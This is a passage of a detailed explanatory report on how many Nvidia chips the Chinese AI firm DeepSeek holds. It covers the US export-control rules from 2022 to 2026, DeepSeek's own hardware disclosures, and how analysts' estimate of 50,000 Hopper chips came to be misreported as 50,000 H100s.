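# DeepSeek's Nvidia chips: competing estimates and the evidence on export-control evasion

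## DeepSeek, Nvidia's chips and the US export rules

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models, the software behind chatbots. It has trained its main models on graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to ship the most powerful of these chips to China, and it has extended the requirement to more chips several times since. DeepSeek has disclosed using a few thousand Nvidia chips for each of its main training runs. Outside analysts and a committee of the US Congress put its stock at 50,000 to 60,000, and US officials allege that some of those chips reached the company in violation of the export rules.

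DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng and two classmates from Zhejiang University founded in 2016 to trade shares by algorithm. Within five years, all of the fund's strategies used AI. High-Flyer built a supercomputer in 2020 for about 200 million yuan, then replaced it in 2021 with Fire-Flyer II, which cost 1 billion yuan and held 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. In April 2023 the fund announced a separate research body for general AI, which became DeepSeek. The two share computers, so DeepSeek may later have used chips that High-Flyer bought for stock trading in 2021 to train a language model. Any count of DeepSeek's chips therefore depends on whether it includes High-Flyer's.

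### The chips in dispute

A GPU does many simple calculations at once, which is what training a language model requires. This report discusses three generations of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs: Ampere (the A100), Hopper (the H100, H800, H20 and H200) and Blackwell (the B200, and the GB200, which joins Blackwell chips to an Nvidia central processor). Nvidia designed the H800 and the H20 for China, each to stay within the US export limits in force at the time.

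The table gives computing speed in teraFLOPS, or trillions of calculations a second, on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads its own memory. It often limits how fast a finished model can produce text, because the chip has to read through the model's stored values for each new piece of a word. Link speed is the rate at which neighbouring chips exchange data. It matters most in training, where thousands of chips work on one model.

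| Chip | Released | 16-bit speed, dense (teraFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence-free sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 1.6–2.0 | 600 | Until 26 August 2022 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 3.35 | 900 | Never |
| H800 | 2022–23 | 989 | 3.35 | 400 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2024 | about 148 | 4.0 | 900 | Until April 2025 |
| H200 | 2024 | 989 | 4.8 | 900 | Never |
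| B200 / GB200 (per chip) | 2024 | 2,250 / 2,500 | 8.0 | 1,800 | Never |

Most of the specifications come from Nvidia, though some need converting. The A100 figures appear here as they do in Nvidia's datasheet. Nvidia advertises 1,979 teraFLOPS for both the H100 and the H200, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips over zeros in the data. The ordinary, or dense, speed is half as high, as Nvidia notes in small print on the H100 datasheet. For Blackwell, Nvidia lists 36,000 teraFLOPS with sparsity for a board of eight B200s, which is 2,250 dense per chip. The 64 TB/s of memory bandwidth in Nvidia's *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2026) is also a total for eight chips. The GB200 speed is calculated from the 360,000 teraFLOPS that Exxact, a hardware vendor, gives for a rack of 72 chips.

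The specifications of the two China-only chips, the H800 and the H20, are less well documented. Lenovo Press, the server maker's technical publisher, describes the H800 as an H100 with slower links and much weaker 64-bit arithmetic, which language models hardly use. The link speed of 400 GB/s comes from zrss, a technical blog whose author found no official specification and relied on resellers' data. The H20's memory and link figures come from Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*, and its speed is commonly quoted in the trade as 148 teraFLOPS. Chiao's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* gives release years for most of the chips. It dates the H800 to 2022, while other accounts give 2023, but the difference does not affect the legal argument.

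Some estimates convert a mixed stock of chips into H100-equivalents, a unit based on computing speed alone. On the table's figures, an A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100, an H20 as 0.15 and a B200 as about 2.3. Fire-Flyer II's 10,000 A100s come to roughly 3,200 H100-equivalents, and 10,000 H20s come to 1,500, although an H20 reads its memory faster than an H100 does. An H800 counts as one H100 because the unit ignores the links between chips. The unit is a reasonable measure of computing power, but it can mislead when the figures are repeated, because a stock of "10,000 H100-equivalents" may contain no H100s.

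### The rules on shipments, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. A so-called chip ban is usually a licence requirement plus a policy for judging applications. Under a "presumption of denial", applicants should expect a refusal. The requirement and the policy can change separately, and the relaxations since the summer of 2025 have all been changes to the policy.

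The US government took the first step on 26 August 2022, when it told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, for any future export to China or Hong Kong of the A100 and the "forthcoming" H100, according to the company filing that WorldECR quoted in *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022). Because the H100 was not yet on the market, Chinese customers were never able to buy one without a licence. According to a follow-up filing, which appears in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022), Nvidia could continue developing the H100, support American customers' A100s until March 2023 and handle orders through its Hong Kong facility. None of these permissions reopened the Chinese market, but the last one means that an H100 in a Hong Kong warehouse was not in itself a sign of smuggling.

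The 2022 limits applied to chips that combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the same computing speed but had slower links, and sold them legally in China.

In October 2023 the government closed that route. Nvidia's August quarterly report (2026) lists the A800 and H800 among the chips that came under the new license requirement, together with the B200 and GB200, which were not yet on sale but exceed the same performance thresholds. The new rules also covered exports to more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it took delivery. Nvidia dates the change to October, while the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*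 (2026) dates the requirement for Chinese-headquartered firms to 17 November 2023. The exact date could matter for an H800 shipped in the weeks between.

After this change, a slower link no longer kept a chip outside the controls. BIS measured a chip mainly by its "total processing performance" (TPP), which is its dense speed in teraFLOPS multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. The A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the main threshold of 4,800, and the H800 scores about 15,800. BIS also limited performance density, which relates the score to the chip's area. Nvidia designed the H20 around both limits. At 148 teraFLOPS, it scores about 2,370. SemiAnalysis, a chip-research firm, described the H20 and two sister chips as right at the limits for both performance and density.

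Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence until April 2025. The US government told the company on 9 April that the chip now needed a licence, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to *Nvidia faces \$5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report carried by Fidelity. This time the government based the requirement on memory and links between chips, where the H20 equals or beats an H100, and extended it to any other chip that matches the H20 in these respects. Nvidia expected to lose \$5.5 billion on unsold stock and orders, but recorded a charge of \$4.5 billion.

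The US government reversed course within months, granting licences for H20 sales to certain Chinese customers from August 2025, according to Nvidia. It still required a licence for these sales. By then, however, the Chinese government was restricting purchases, and Nvidia could not sell its H20 inventory.

The H200 followed a similar course. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship it to "approved customers" in China, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is below both limits, with a TPP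 of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 GB/s. The rule also requires that an independent laboratory in the United States test samples from each shipment, that sales of the product to China and Macau not exceed half of its sales to American users, and that the buyer screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.

The 2026 rule's more lenient review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China and for re-exports from third countries, such as an H200 sold to a Chinese laboratory through a reseller in Singapore or Malaysia.

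US chipmakers have permission to sell far more of these chips to Chinese buyers than have arrived. The approvals cover about 880,000 chips, including AMD's comparable MI325X, according to congressional records cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. Nvidia reported in August 2026 that it had shipped only a fraction of the chips it was allowed to, again because of Chinese restrictions. Those shipments brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue for the quarter, or under \$890 million.

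The B200, a Blackwell chip, fails both tests of the January rule, with a TPP of 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 and memory bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s, so an application to send one to China still faces a presumption of denial. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era scheme for licensing chips worldwide, which left it unclear whether the 2023 licence requirement still covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring. Quartz (2026), drawing on Reuters, asked whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had already acquired Blackwell chips through subsidiaries without the required licences.

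### What the dates mean for a chip in China

Whether a chip's presence in China is evidence of an export violation depends on the model and, for some models, the delivery date. A company needed no licence to receive A100s in 2021, H800s in the summer of 2023, or H20s before April 2025, and it could keep those chips when later rules restricted new shipments. H100s and Blackwell chips have always required a licence, so if one is in China without a licence, somebody broke the rules to get it there.

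"Hopper" covers the H100, which Chinese buyers could never obtain freely, as well as the H800 and H20, which they could. An estimate that DeepSeek has 50,000 Hopper chips therefore can't show whether export rules were broken without a breakdown by chip model, which is much harder to establish than the total.

The date a chip was first imported does not always determine whether a company holds it lawfully. BIS also controls transfers within China, so a company that bought a second-hand A100 from another Chinese firm in 2024 cannot rely on the seller having imported it in 2021. Separate rules restrict the use of controlled chips in supercomputers above a certain size. One outside group, quoted in the report that Fidelity carried, argued that the machine DeepSeek used to train its V3 model probably breached these rules. If so, even lawfully imported chips could have ended up in an unlawful installation.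 This is the group's view, not a finding by BIS or a court.

### Holdings, access and use

Figures for a company's chips can also disagree because they count different things. *Holdings* are the chips a company owns. *Access* covers all the chips on which it can run its work, including those it rents and those that belong to an affiliate. *Use*, the narrowest count, covers only the chips it is known to have employed for a given model. High-Flyer's A100s were its own holdings, but DeepSeek had access to them through the shared computers. A cluster rented in Malaysia would add to DeepSeek's access but not to its holdings. The final training run, which produces the released model, may occupy a couple of thousand chips while others are used for experiments or for answering customers' questions.

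The Korea Times headline uses "Chinese access to American chip technology" to cover three different things: smuggled servers, which become somebody's holdings; 880,000 approved sales, most of which may never happen; and data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor, about 65% of which Chinese technology companies lease. Only the leasing is access in the strict sense. A reader who used the headline to judge how many chips China has would count hardware that has never left Malaysia as well as hardware in China.

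Much of the apparent contradiction over DeepSeek's chips comes from comparing different quantities. The company reports using a few thousand chips for a training run, while the analysts' figure of 50,000 is an estimate of how many it holds or can access, depending on who repeats it. Both figures could be correct. The distinction also matters legally, because an H100 that DeepSeek rents in Malaysia has not been shipped to China, and renting falls under different rules, which the US government tightened in November 2026.

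## What DeepSeek has disclosed: a few thousand chips, lawfully bought

DeepSeek has described its hardware in several technical papers and one engineering post, and Nvidia has vouched for part of the account. The disclosures cover about 10,000 A100s at High-Flyer and a little over 2,000 H800s, which DeepSeek used to train and run its main models. Chinese companies could buy both chips without a licence at the time. If these were all the chips it had, DeepSeek built its models on modest, legal hardware and compensated with engineering.

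### High-Flyer's A100s

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Liang Wenfeng and DeepSeek staff, gives the most detailed description of the older chips. Fire-Flyer II's A100s sat in about 1,250 servers of eight chips each, with nearly 200 more servers for storage. The team designed the machine mainly for models much smaller than today's chatbots. To save money, the team used A100s that plug into ordinary server slots instead of Nvidia's DGX machines. In tests, each chip reached about 83% of the speed of an A100 in a DGX, and the whole cluster cost about half as much as one made of DGX machines. When large language models arrived, the engineers added faster links between pairs of chips.

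Liang's interviews with the Chinese business outlet 暗涌Waves contain the same number. The outlet's *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) adds that the cluster's predecessor had 1,100 GPUs. In 2024, Liang's interviewer, Lily Yu, described High-Flyer as the only company outside the technology giants with such a reserve.

The timing of Liang's purchases supports DeepSeek's account that it bought its chips lawfully. He began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021, before the US export controls, according to Fortune (2025), which cites the Financial Times. One of his business partners recalled that Liang talked about a 10,000-chip cluster when they first met, and that the partner did not take him seriously.

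DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, funded it fully, and DeepSeek had no plans to seek outside investors, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of the later interview. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes Liang as saying in 2024 that money had never been the problem, but that the bans on advanced chips were. His complaint fits with DeepSeek being short of the best chips, but it also shows that the company wanted them and could pay for them.

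### 2,048 H800s for V3

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists a training cluster of 2,048 H800s and breaks down the work in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). In September 2025, DeepSeek published a similar breakdown for R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. The costs in the table assume that each chip rents for $2 an hour.

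| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining on general text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero, a preliminary model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
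| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The V3 total is consistent with the size of the cluster. Dividing 2,788,000 GPU-hours by 2,048 chips gives 1,361 hours, or about 57 days. DeepSeek reported that each trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) took 3.7 days, which comes to about 55 days for the 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining and agrees with its statement that pretraining took less than two months.

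The widely cited $5.6 million is the same total of GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 per hour. It estimates what renting the chips for 57 days would have cost, and DeepSeek did not present it as the price of its hardware. High-Flyer had paid roughly $150 million for the A100 cluster alone.

### Checking the V3 figure

Outsiders can test the GPU-hours with a standard formula for the computing that a training run needs:

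operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that a model learns. To process one token, the chips multiply each parameter by an input and add the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture-of-experts" model and uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so 37 billion is the number that belongs in the formula:

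6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

An H800 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 35% of that maximum is a reasonable assumption for a large run. At that rate an H800 performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and pretraining would take about 2.64 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.664 million DeepSeek reported.

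The close match makes the estimate look more reliable than it is, because the result depends heavily on the assumed 35%. At 25% the answer would be 3.7 million GPU-hours, and at 50% it would be 1.8 million. Running the calculation backwards is more informative. DeepSeek's figures imply that its chips ran at about 34.6% of their 16-bit maximum, which is ordinary. DeepSeek also did most of the heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which an H800 can process twice as fast in theory, so that rate was easier to reach.

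According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Meta used 30.84 million H100 hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, about eleven times as many GPU hours as DeepSeek reported for V3. Llama also uses about eleven times as many parameters for every token, 405 billion compared with V3's 37 billion, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. V3's design therefore explains most of the difference, without any hidden chips.

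The check has limits. Anyone can confirm the number of parameters from the model's published files, but the number of tokens comes from DeepSeek alone, and twice as many tokens would have taken twice the GPU-hours. The formula also can't establish the size of the cluster, since 4,096 chips would have done the same work in half the time. Most importantly for the legal dispute, it can't distinguish an H800 from a banned H100, because the two calculate at the same speed.

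The engineering that DeepSeek describes is the better evidence of which chip it used. The H800 and H100 differ mainly in their links to other chips, and V3's design relied heavily on those links. Without special measures, exchanging data between servers would have taken about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, to do both at once, and sent each token to no more than four servers. It reported a link speed of 160 GB/s between chips in the same server. The H800's links are rated at 200 GB/s each way (400 GB/s in total), and the H100's at 450 GB/s each way. A working speed of 160 GB/s is therefore plausible for an H800 but would be very low for an H100.

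DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) presents the model's whole design as a response to hardware constraints. This supports the H800 account, but not conclusively, because the network between servers was much slower still, at 50 GB/s, and a team with H100s would also have had reason to economise on it. The paper also comes from the company whose hardware is in question.

### What the V3 figure leaves out

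DeepSeek says in the V3 report that its total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a model to see what difference it makes. Developers run many of these before settling on a final design, and DeepSeek has never published their total cost.

The same report describes some of this work. Before relying on 8-bit arithmetic, DeepSeek used it to train two smaller models on about a trillion tokens and compared them with 16-bit versions. It also used a model from the R1 series to teach V3 to reason. The 5,000 GPU-hours it lists for post-training can hardly include training that model, since R1-Zero later took 101,000.

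Even a complete account of V3 would cover only the chips DeepSeek used for it, not all the chips it held. A company with 50,000 H800s could have trained V3 on 4% of them, used the rest for experiments, other models and customers, and published the same report. So critics can't use a fleet of 50,000 chips to show that the $5.6 million figure was false, and DeepSeek's defenders can't use that figure to show that the fleet was small.

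### 512 H800s for R1

DeepSeek published no training cost when it released R1 in January 2025. The first estimate came that September, with the peer-reviewed version of the paper in *Nature*, CTV News reported. The figures are also in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek used 512 H800s, a quarter of the V3 cluster, for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and another 80 hours to train R1. That works out to 101,376 and 40,960 GPU-hours, which match the rounded figures in the table.

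The $294,000 total covers only the step from V3 to R1. DeepSeek started from the base version of V3 and trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives rewards for good answers. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* makes the same point and puts the cost of the base model at about $6 million. By DeepSeek's own figures, the base model and the R1 step together cost about $5.9 million.

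The supplement's one new fact about hardware is that DeepSeek prepared for R1 by experimenting on A100s with a smaller model of 30 billion parameters. DeepSeek gave no GPU-hours for these experiments, and the cost table covers only H800s. High-Flyer's cluster is an obvious and lawful source for the A100s, though The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* presents their use as an admission. The detail matters more for estimating the size of the fleet, because it shows that DeepSeek was using A100s for language-model research alongside its H800s. A count of its computing power should therefore include both.

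### About 2,200 H800s to serve users

DeepSeek's only disclosure about its day-to-day operations is an early 2025 post about its inference system, the computers that run finished models to answer users. According to *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), an unofficial copy of the post, all V3 and R1 services ran on H800s. Over 24 hours on 27 and 28 February, they used 278 eight-chip servers at the peak (2,224 H800s) and 226.75 on average (1,814 H800s).

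DeepSeek put the daily cost at $87,072, a figure that Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) also reports. The figure is 1,814 chips multiplied by 24 hours at $2 per chip per hour, so it adds no independent evidence. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used groups of 32 H800s to process users' prompts and groups of 144 to generate the answers. This paper also draws on DeepSeek's own publications.

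The post contains the best evidence for a small fleet. DeepSeek said it put all its servers on inference when demand was high during the day, then moved some to research and training at night. If "all" is literal, DeepSeek had 278 H800 servers, 22 more than the 256 it used to train V3, and one cluster would have trained the models and then served them. But "all" could mean all the servers set aside for V3 and R1, and DeepSeek's researchers presumably needed some chips during the day too.

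The figure of 2,224 is most safely read as the minimum number of H800s DeepSeek could use in February 2025. Adding High-Flyer's A100s brings the disclosed total to about 12,200 chips, or some 5,400 H100-equivalents. The chip count is well above the "few thousand" that DeepSeek reported for any one model, and about a quarter of the analysts' 50,000. The post mentions no H20s, although Nvidia could still sell them to Chinese customers without a licence at the time.

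### No hardware figures for V4

DeepSeek was much less open about V4, which it released as a preview in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers the model's design, software and training data at length, but its sections on infrastructure and training give no chip model, number of chips, GPU-hours or cost. DeepSeek mentions "NVIDIA GPUs and HUAWEI Ascend NPUs" only as the hardware on which it tested a method for overlapping communication with calculation. The test does not show whether DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia's chips or on Huawei's Ascend, a Chinese alternative.

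The paper gives one indirect clue about which chip DeepSeek used. Part of the software lets groups of processors inside a chip share memory directly, a feature Nvidia introduced with Hopper. That suggests a chip newer than the A100, but it could be a lawful H800, an H100 or a Blackwell chip. The missing chip name matters because news reports have alleged that DeepSeek trained on banned Blackwell chips.

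DeepSeek did publish the models' sizes, so the formula still gives a rough estimate of the computation involved. The larger of V4's two versions, V4-Pro, uses 49 billion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Flash uses 13 billion and trained on 32 trillion. Together they required about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, 3.7 times as many as V3. On H800s at 35% of their maximum speed, that comes to about 9.8 million GPU-hours, or 200 days on a cluster the size of V3's. The real figure must be higher, because the formula omits some of the extra work on very long documents and all of the post-training, in which DeepSeek used more than ten specialist models as teachers.

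In the 16 months between V3 and V4, DeepSeek had time for 200 days of training on 2,048 H800s, but only if those chips were not busy with something else. In February 2025, serving users took an average of 1,814 of the 2,224 H800s in the post. The remaining 410 would have needed more than two and a half years to pretrain both versions of V4. Unless traffic fell sharply, DeepSeek must have had other modern chips by the time it trained V4. These could have been legal, such as additional H800s, H20s bought before April 2025, rented capacity or Huawei's chips. But the disclosures up to early 2025 can't fully describe the hardware behind V4.

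### What Nvidia confirmed

R1's release in January 2025 led investors to sell technology shares, including Nvidia's. Within days, an Nvidia spokesperson praised DeepSeek's work and described the computing behind it as fully compliant with export controls. This support was valuable because Nvidia made the chips, but it came in a brief comment to the press that gave no chip models, quantities or delivery dates. The comment concerned the models DeepSeek had just released, so it did not cover every chip the company owned or could use. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in saying this, since evidence of smuggling would have strengthened the case for tighter controls on its sales to China.

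After the Nature paper appeared in September 2025, Nvidia confirmed that the H800s used for R1 were delivered before the US restrictions took effect, according to The Decoder. The legality of an H800 purchase depends on the delivery date, and the V3 and R1 papers identify the chip but don't include the date DeepSeek acquired it.

Nvidia's reported confirmation covers only 512 chips. DeepSeek may well have drawn them from the V3 cluster, in which case the cluster's other 1,536 chips probably arrived in the same period. The confirmation is even weaker evidence about whether DeepSeek also had H100s, because Nvidia sells most of its chips through server makers and distributors, and its records would normally show a smuggled chip as a lawful sale to another buyer.

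## The analysts' estimate: about 50,000 Hopper chips

DeepSeek's own disclosures add up to about 12,200 chips. The figure of 50,000 comes from one analyst, Dylan Patel of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, who was counting several kinds of Hopper chip together. In January 2025 the heads of two American AI companies, Alexandr Wang and Dario Amodei, both said DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, which Chinese companies could not buy without a licence. Amodei soon corrected himself, but by then the press had widely repeated Wang's claim.

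### Who said it, and when

Patel published the number first. In November 2024 he wrote on X that DeepSeek had "over 50k Hopper GPUs", according to Stratechery, a newsletter by the technology analyst Ben Thompson. The timing counts in the estimate's favour, because DeepSeek released V3 a month later and Patel can't have come up with the number to explain away the model's low training cost.

On 23 January 2025, three days after the release of R1, Wang told CNBC at the World Economic Forum in Davos that, in his understanding, DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not talk about them because of the US export controls. At the time, he ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to OpenAI, Google and Meta (Newsio, 2025). Fortune (2025) quotes his remark together with the response of Elon Musk, whose company xAI also competes with DeepSeek. Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview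 on 27 January, which publicised the claim but added no evidence.

Wang gave no source in the passages that the press quoted. Thompson did not know where Wang got the number but guessed that it came from Patel's post. The German technology site heise also suspected a misunderstanding, since the H100, H800 and H20 are all Hopper chips and supposedly came to 50,000 together. Wang's figure is more likely a garbled version of Patel's estimate than separate information from his work with American laboratories, because he gave the same round number two months after Patel did and never set out any evidence of his own.

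Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more careful. His essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which Willison (2025) linked to on 29 January in a blog entry of the same title, said that others had reported the figure of 50,000 Hopper chips and that it might not be true. He credited SemiAnalysis with the breakdown into H100s, H800s and H20s. In a footnote he withdrew his own earlier references to "50,000 H100's", explaining that he had taken "Hopper" to mean the best-known Hopper chip. Wang could easily have made the same mistake.

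SemiAnalysis published its full report on 31 January, two days after the essay, so Amodei presumably relied on something the firm had already circulated. Patel had also spoken to the Financial Times by then. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Has Spent Over $500 Million on Nvidia Chips* quotes him as saying DeepSeek had spent "well over $500 million on GPUs" in its history.

The post, the newspaper quotation and the report all come from Patel or his firm, and Amodei was repeating them. The Washington research institute CSIS also relies on SemiAnalysis for the count in its later, much-cited *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. CSIS had its own industry sources on other subjects, such as smuggling, but cited none of them for how many chips DeepSeek had. It adds that SemiAnalysis had drawn on anonymous industry sources.

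### What SemiAnalysis estimated

*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) is partly paywalled, so the table combines its free text with the fuller breakdown that heise and CSIS reported.

| Chip | Estimated number | What the free text says about it | Licence-free sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | High-Flyer invested in them in 2021 | Until August 2022 |
| H800 | about 10,000 | DeepSeek has access to them | Until October 2023 |
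| H100 | about 10,000 | DeepSeek has access to them | Never |
| H20 | about 30,000 | DeepSeek has "orders for many more"; no number | Until April 2025 |
| **Hopper chips** | **about 50,000** | DeepSeek has access to them | |
| **All chips** | **about 60,000** | No total | |

The 60,000 total differs from the 50,000 total only by including High-Flyer's A100s, which are not Hopper chips. People who cite 60,000, as a congressional committee later did, may therefore be describing the same fleet as people who cite 50,000.

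SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepSeek had "access to" the Hopper chips, but did not claim that DeepSeek owned them all. It believed DeepSeek shared the chips with the hedge fund High-Flyer, and that the two kept them in more than one place and used them for trading as well as for research, training and serving users. High-Flyer may therefore have been using some of the chips at any given time. Access could also include rented chips, though SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek mostly ran its own data centres.

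The H20s, which make up more than half of the Hopper total, are the least clear part of the estimate. In the free text, the analysts put the number of Hopper chips at around 50,000, identify about 20,000 of them as H800s and H100s, and add that DeepSeek has orders for many more H20s. This could mean that DeepSeek already had 30,000 H20s and had ordered others, or that the 30,000 were the order and DeepSeek was still waiting for some or all of them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cautiously attributed to Patel an estimate of at least 20,000 Hopper chips, half of them H100s and half H800s. That minimum is less than half the figure in the CSIS account, although both cite the same firm.

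SemiAnalysis was confident that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had invested more than $500 million in GPUs. That figure is a minimum and excludes the ordinary processors, memory and network equipment that servers also need. The firm used its cost model to estimate the capital cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

According to heise, the $1.6 billion would pay for servers for all 60,000 chips, or about $27,000 a chip, so it includes the H20s, whether or not they had arrived. SemiAnalysis does not say in the free part of its text what period the $944 million covers. Spread over 60,000 chips and one year, it would come to about $1.80 per chip per hour. That is close to the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for renting an H800, and a rental price has to cover buying the chip as well as running it. The $944 million therefore probably covers several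 years.

The capital cost estimate also seems to have changed soon after publication. Deccan Herald, citing the same SemiAnalysis analysis, reported $1.3 billion, while the current text gives $1.6 billion and CSIS gives $1.63 billion. The free text does not explain the difference. A change of $300 million is large enough to show that the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about the fleet or prices.

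The firm has not published how it counted DeepSeek's chips. It refers readers who want more detail to its Accelerator Model, a product for paying clients. Such a firm can learn a lot from suppliers and server makers, who would often refuse to be named. But without the method, an outsider cannot tell whether the figure of 10,000 H100s comes from shipping records, one well-placed source or an inference about what DeepSeek must have needed.

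The free part of the report gives a general explanation of how DeepSeek got so many chips. It calls the lag in export controls "the key", meaning that the rules covered each chip only after Chinese companies had had time to buy it. On this account, most of the fleet was lawful. DeepSeek could have bought the A100s, H800s and H20s, which make up five-sixths of the 60,000 chips, without a licence at some point.

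### How "Hopper" became "H100"

Patel and colleagues corrected the confusion in their report, writing that 50,000 Hopper GPUs "is not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed". This came eight days after Wang's interview, and many readers had already seen the wrong version. *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs*, Zafar's article on the hardware site Wccftech, put Wang's number in its headline. It also described the Hopper line as consisting of the H100 and the H200 and presented the H800 only as an alternative that Nvidia had made for China, so a reader would not have guessed that the H800 is a Hopper chip too.

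Other outlets made the claim sound more certain than it was. Wang had offered "my understanding", but The Express Tribune wrote that he had "confirmed" DeepSeek's use of banned H100s. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* named the right chip family but reported that DeepSeek "has a fleet of" 50,000 Hopper GPUs, rather than access to them. CSIS carefully distinguished the three chips, but it reported that SemiAnalysis claimed to have evidence of *at least* 10,000 H100s, when SemiAnalysis had stated in its free text only a belief that there were *about* 10,000. Sherwood News was among the more sceptical outlets and described most of the suspicions about DeepSeek's chips as speculation.

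The mix of chips that SemiAnalysis described would provide roughly half the computing power of 50,000 H100s for training, because the H20 is much slower than the H100. The gap is smaller when the chips are serving users, where the H20's fast memory helps.

The confusion matters even more for the legal question. If DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s in China, somebody must have broken the export rules for every one of them. If SemiAnalysis was right, violations could have involved only about 10,000 chips. That would still be a very large breach, with hardware worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but it is a fifth of what Wang alleged. His explanation for DeepSeek's silence also fails for most of the chips. DeepSeek had no legal reason to hide H800s bought before October 2023, and it had named the H800 in the V3 report a month before he spoke.

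Amodei wrote that his correction did not change the situation much. That is fair for his comparison of companies' total spending, because he put the cost of 50,000 Hopper chips of any kind at around $1 billion. The correction does change his argument about smuggling. Later in the same essay, he reasoned that if DeepSeek had any H100s, they must have been smuggled, and he concluded that some of its chips "seem very likely to have been smuggled". The only support for that conclusion is SemiAnalysis's count of H100s. Amodei also acknowledged Nvidia's statement that DeepSeek's work complied with the controls.

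Even a correct count of 10,000 H100s would not prove export-control evasion, because the estimate covers chips DeepSeek had access to, which could include chips rented abroad. SemiAnalysis believes DeepSeek mostly used its own data centres, which makes it unlikely that all 10,000 were rented, but the free part of its report does not give the location of any of them.

### The case for a large fleet

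Supporters of the estimate first point to the experiments that the $5.6 million total for V3 leaves out. Patel and colleagues compared that total to a single line in a list of parts, which is a poor guide to the price of the whole product. Their main example of the omitted work is multi-head latent attention, a technique that DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model in May 2024. A chatbot keeps a running record of the conversation in memory, and the technique compresses that record by about 93%, so one chip can serve more users. According to SemiAnalysis, a team needed several months and many GPU-hours to develop it.

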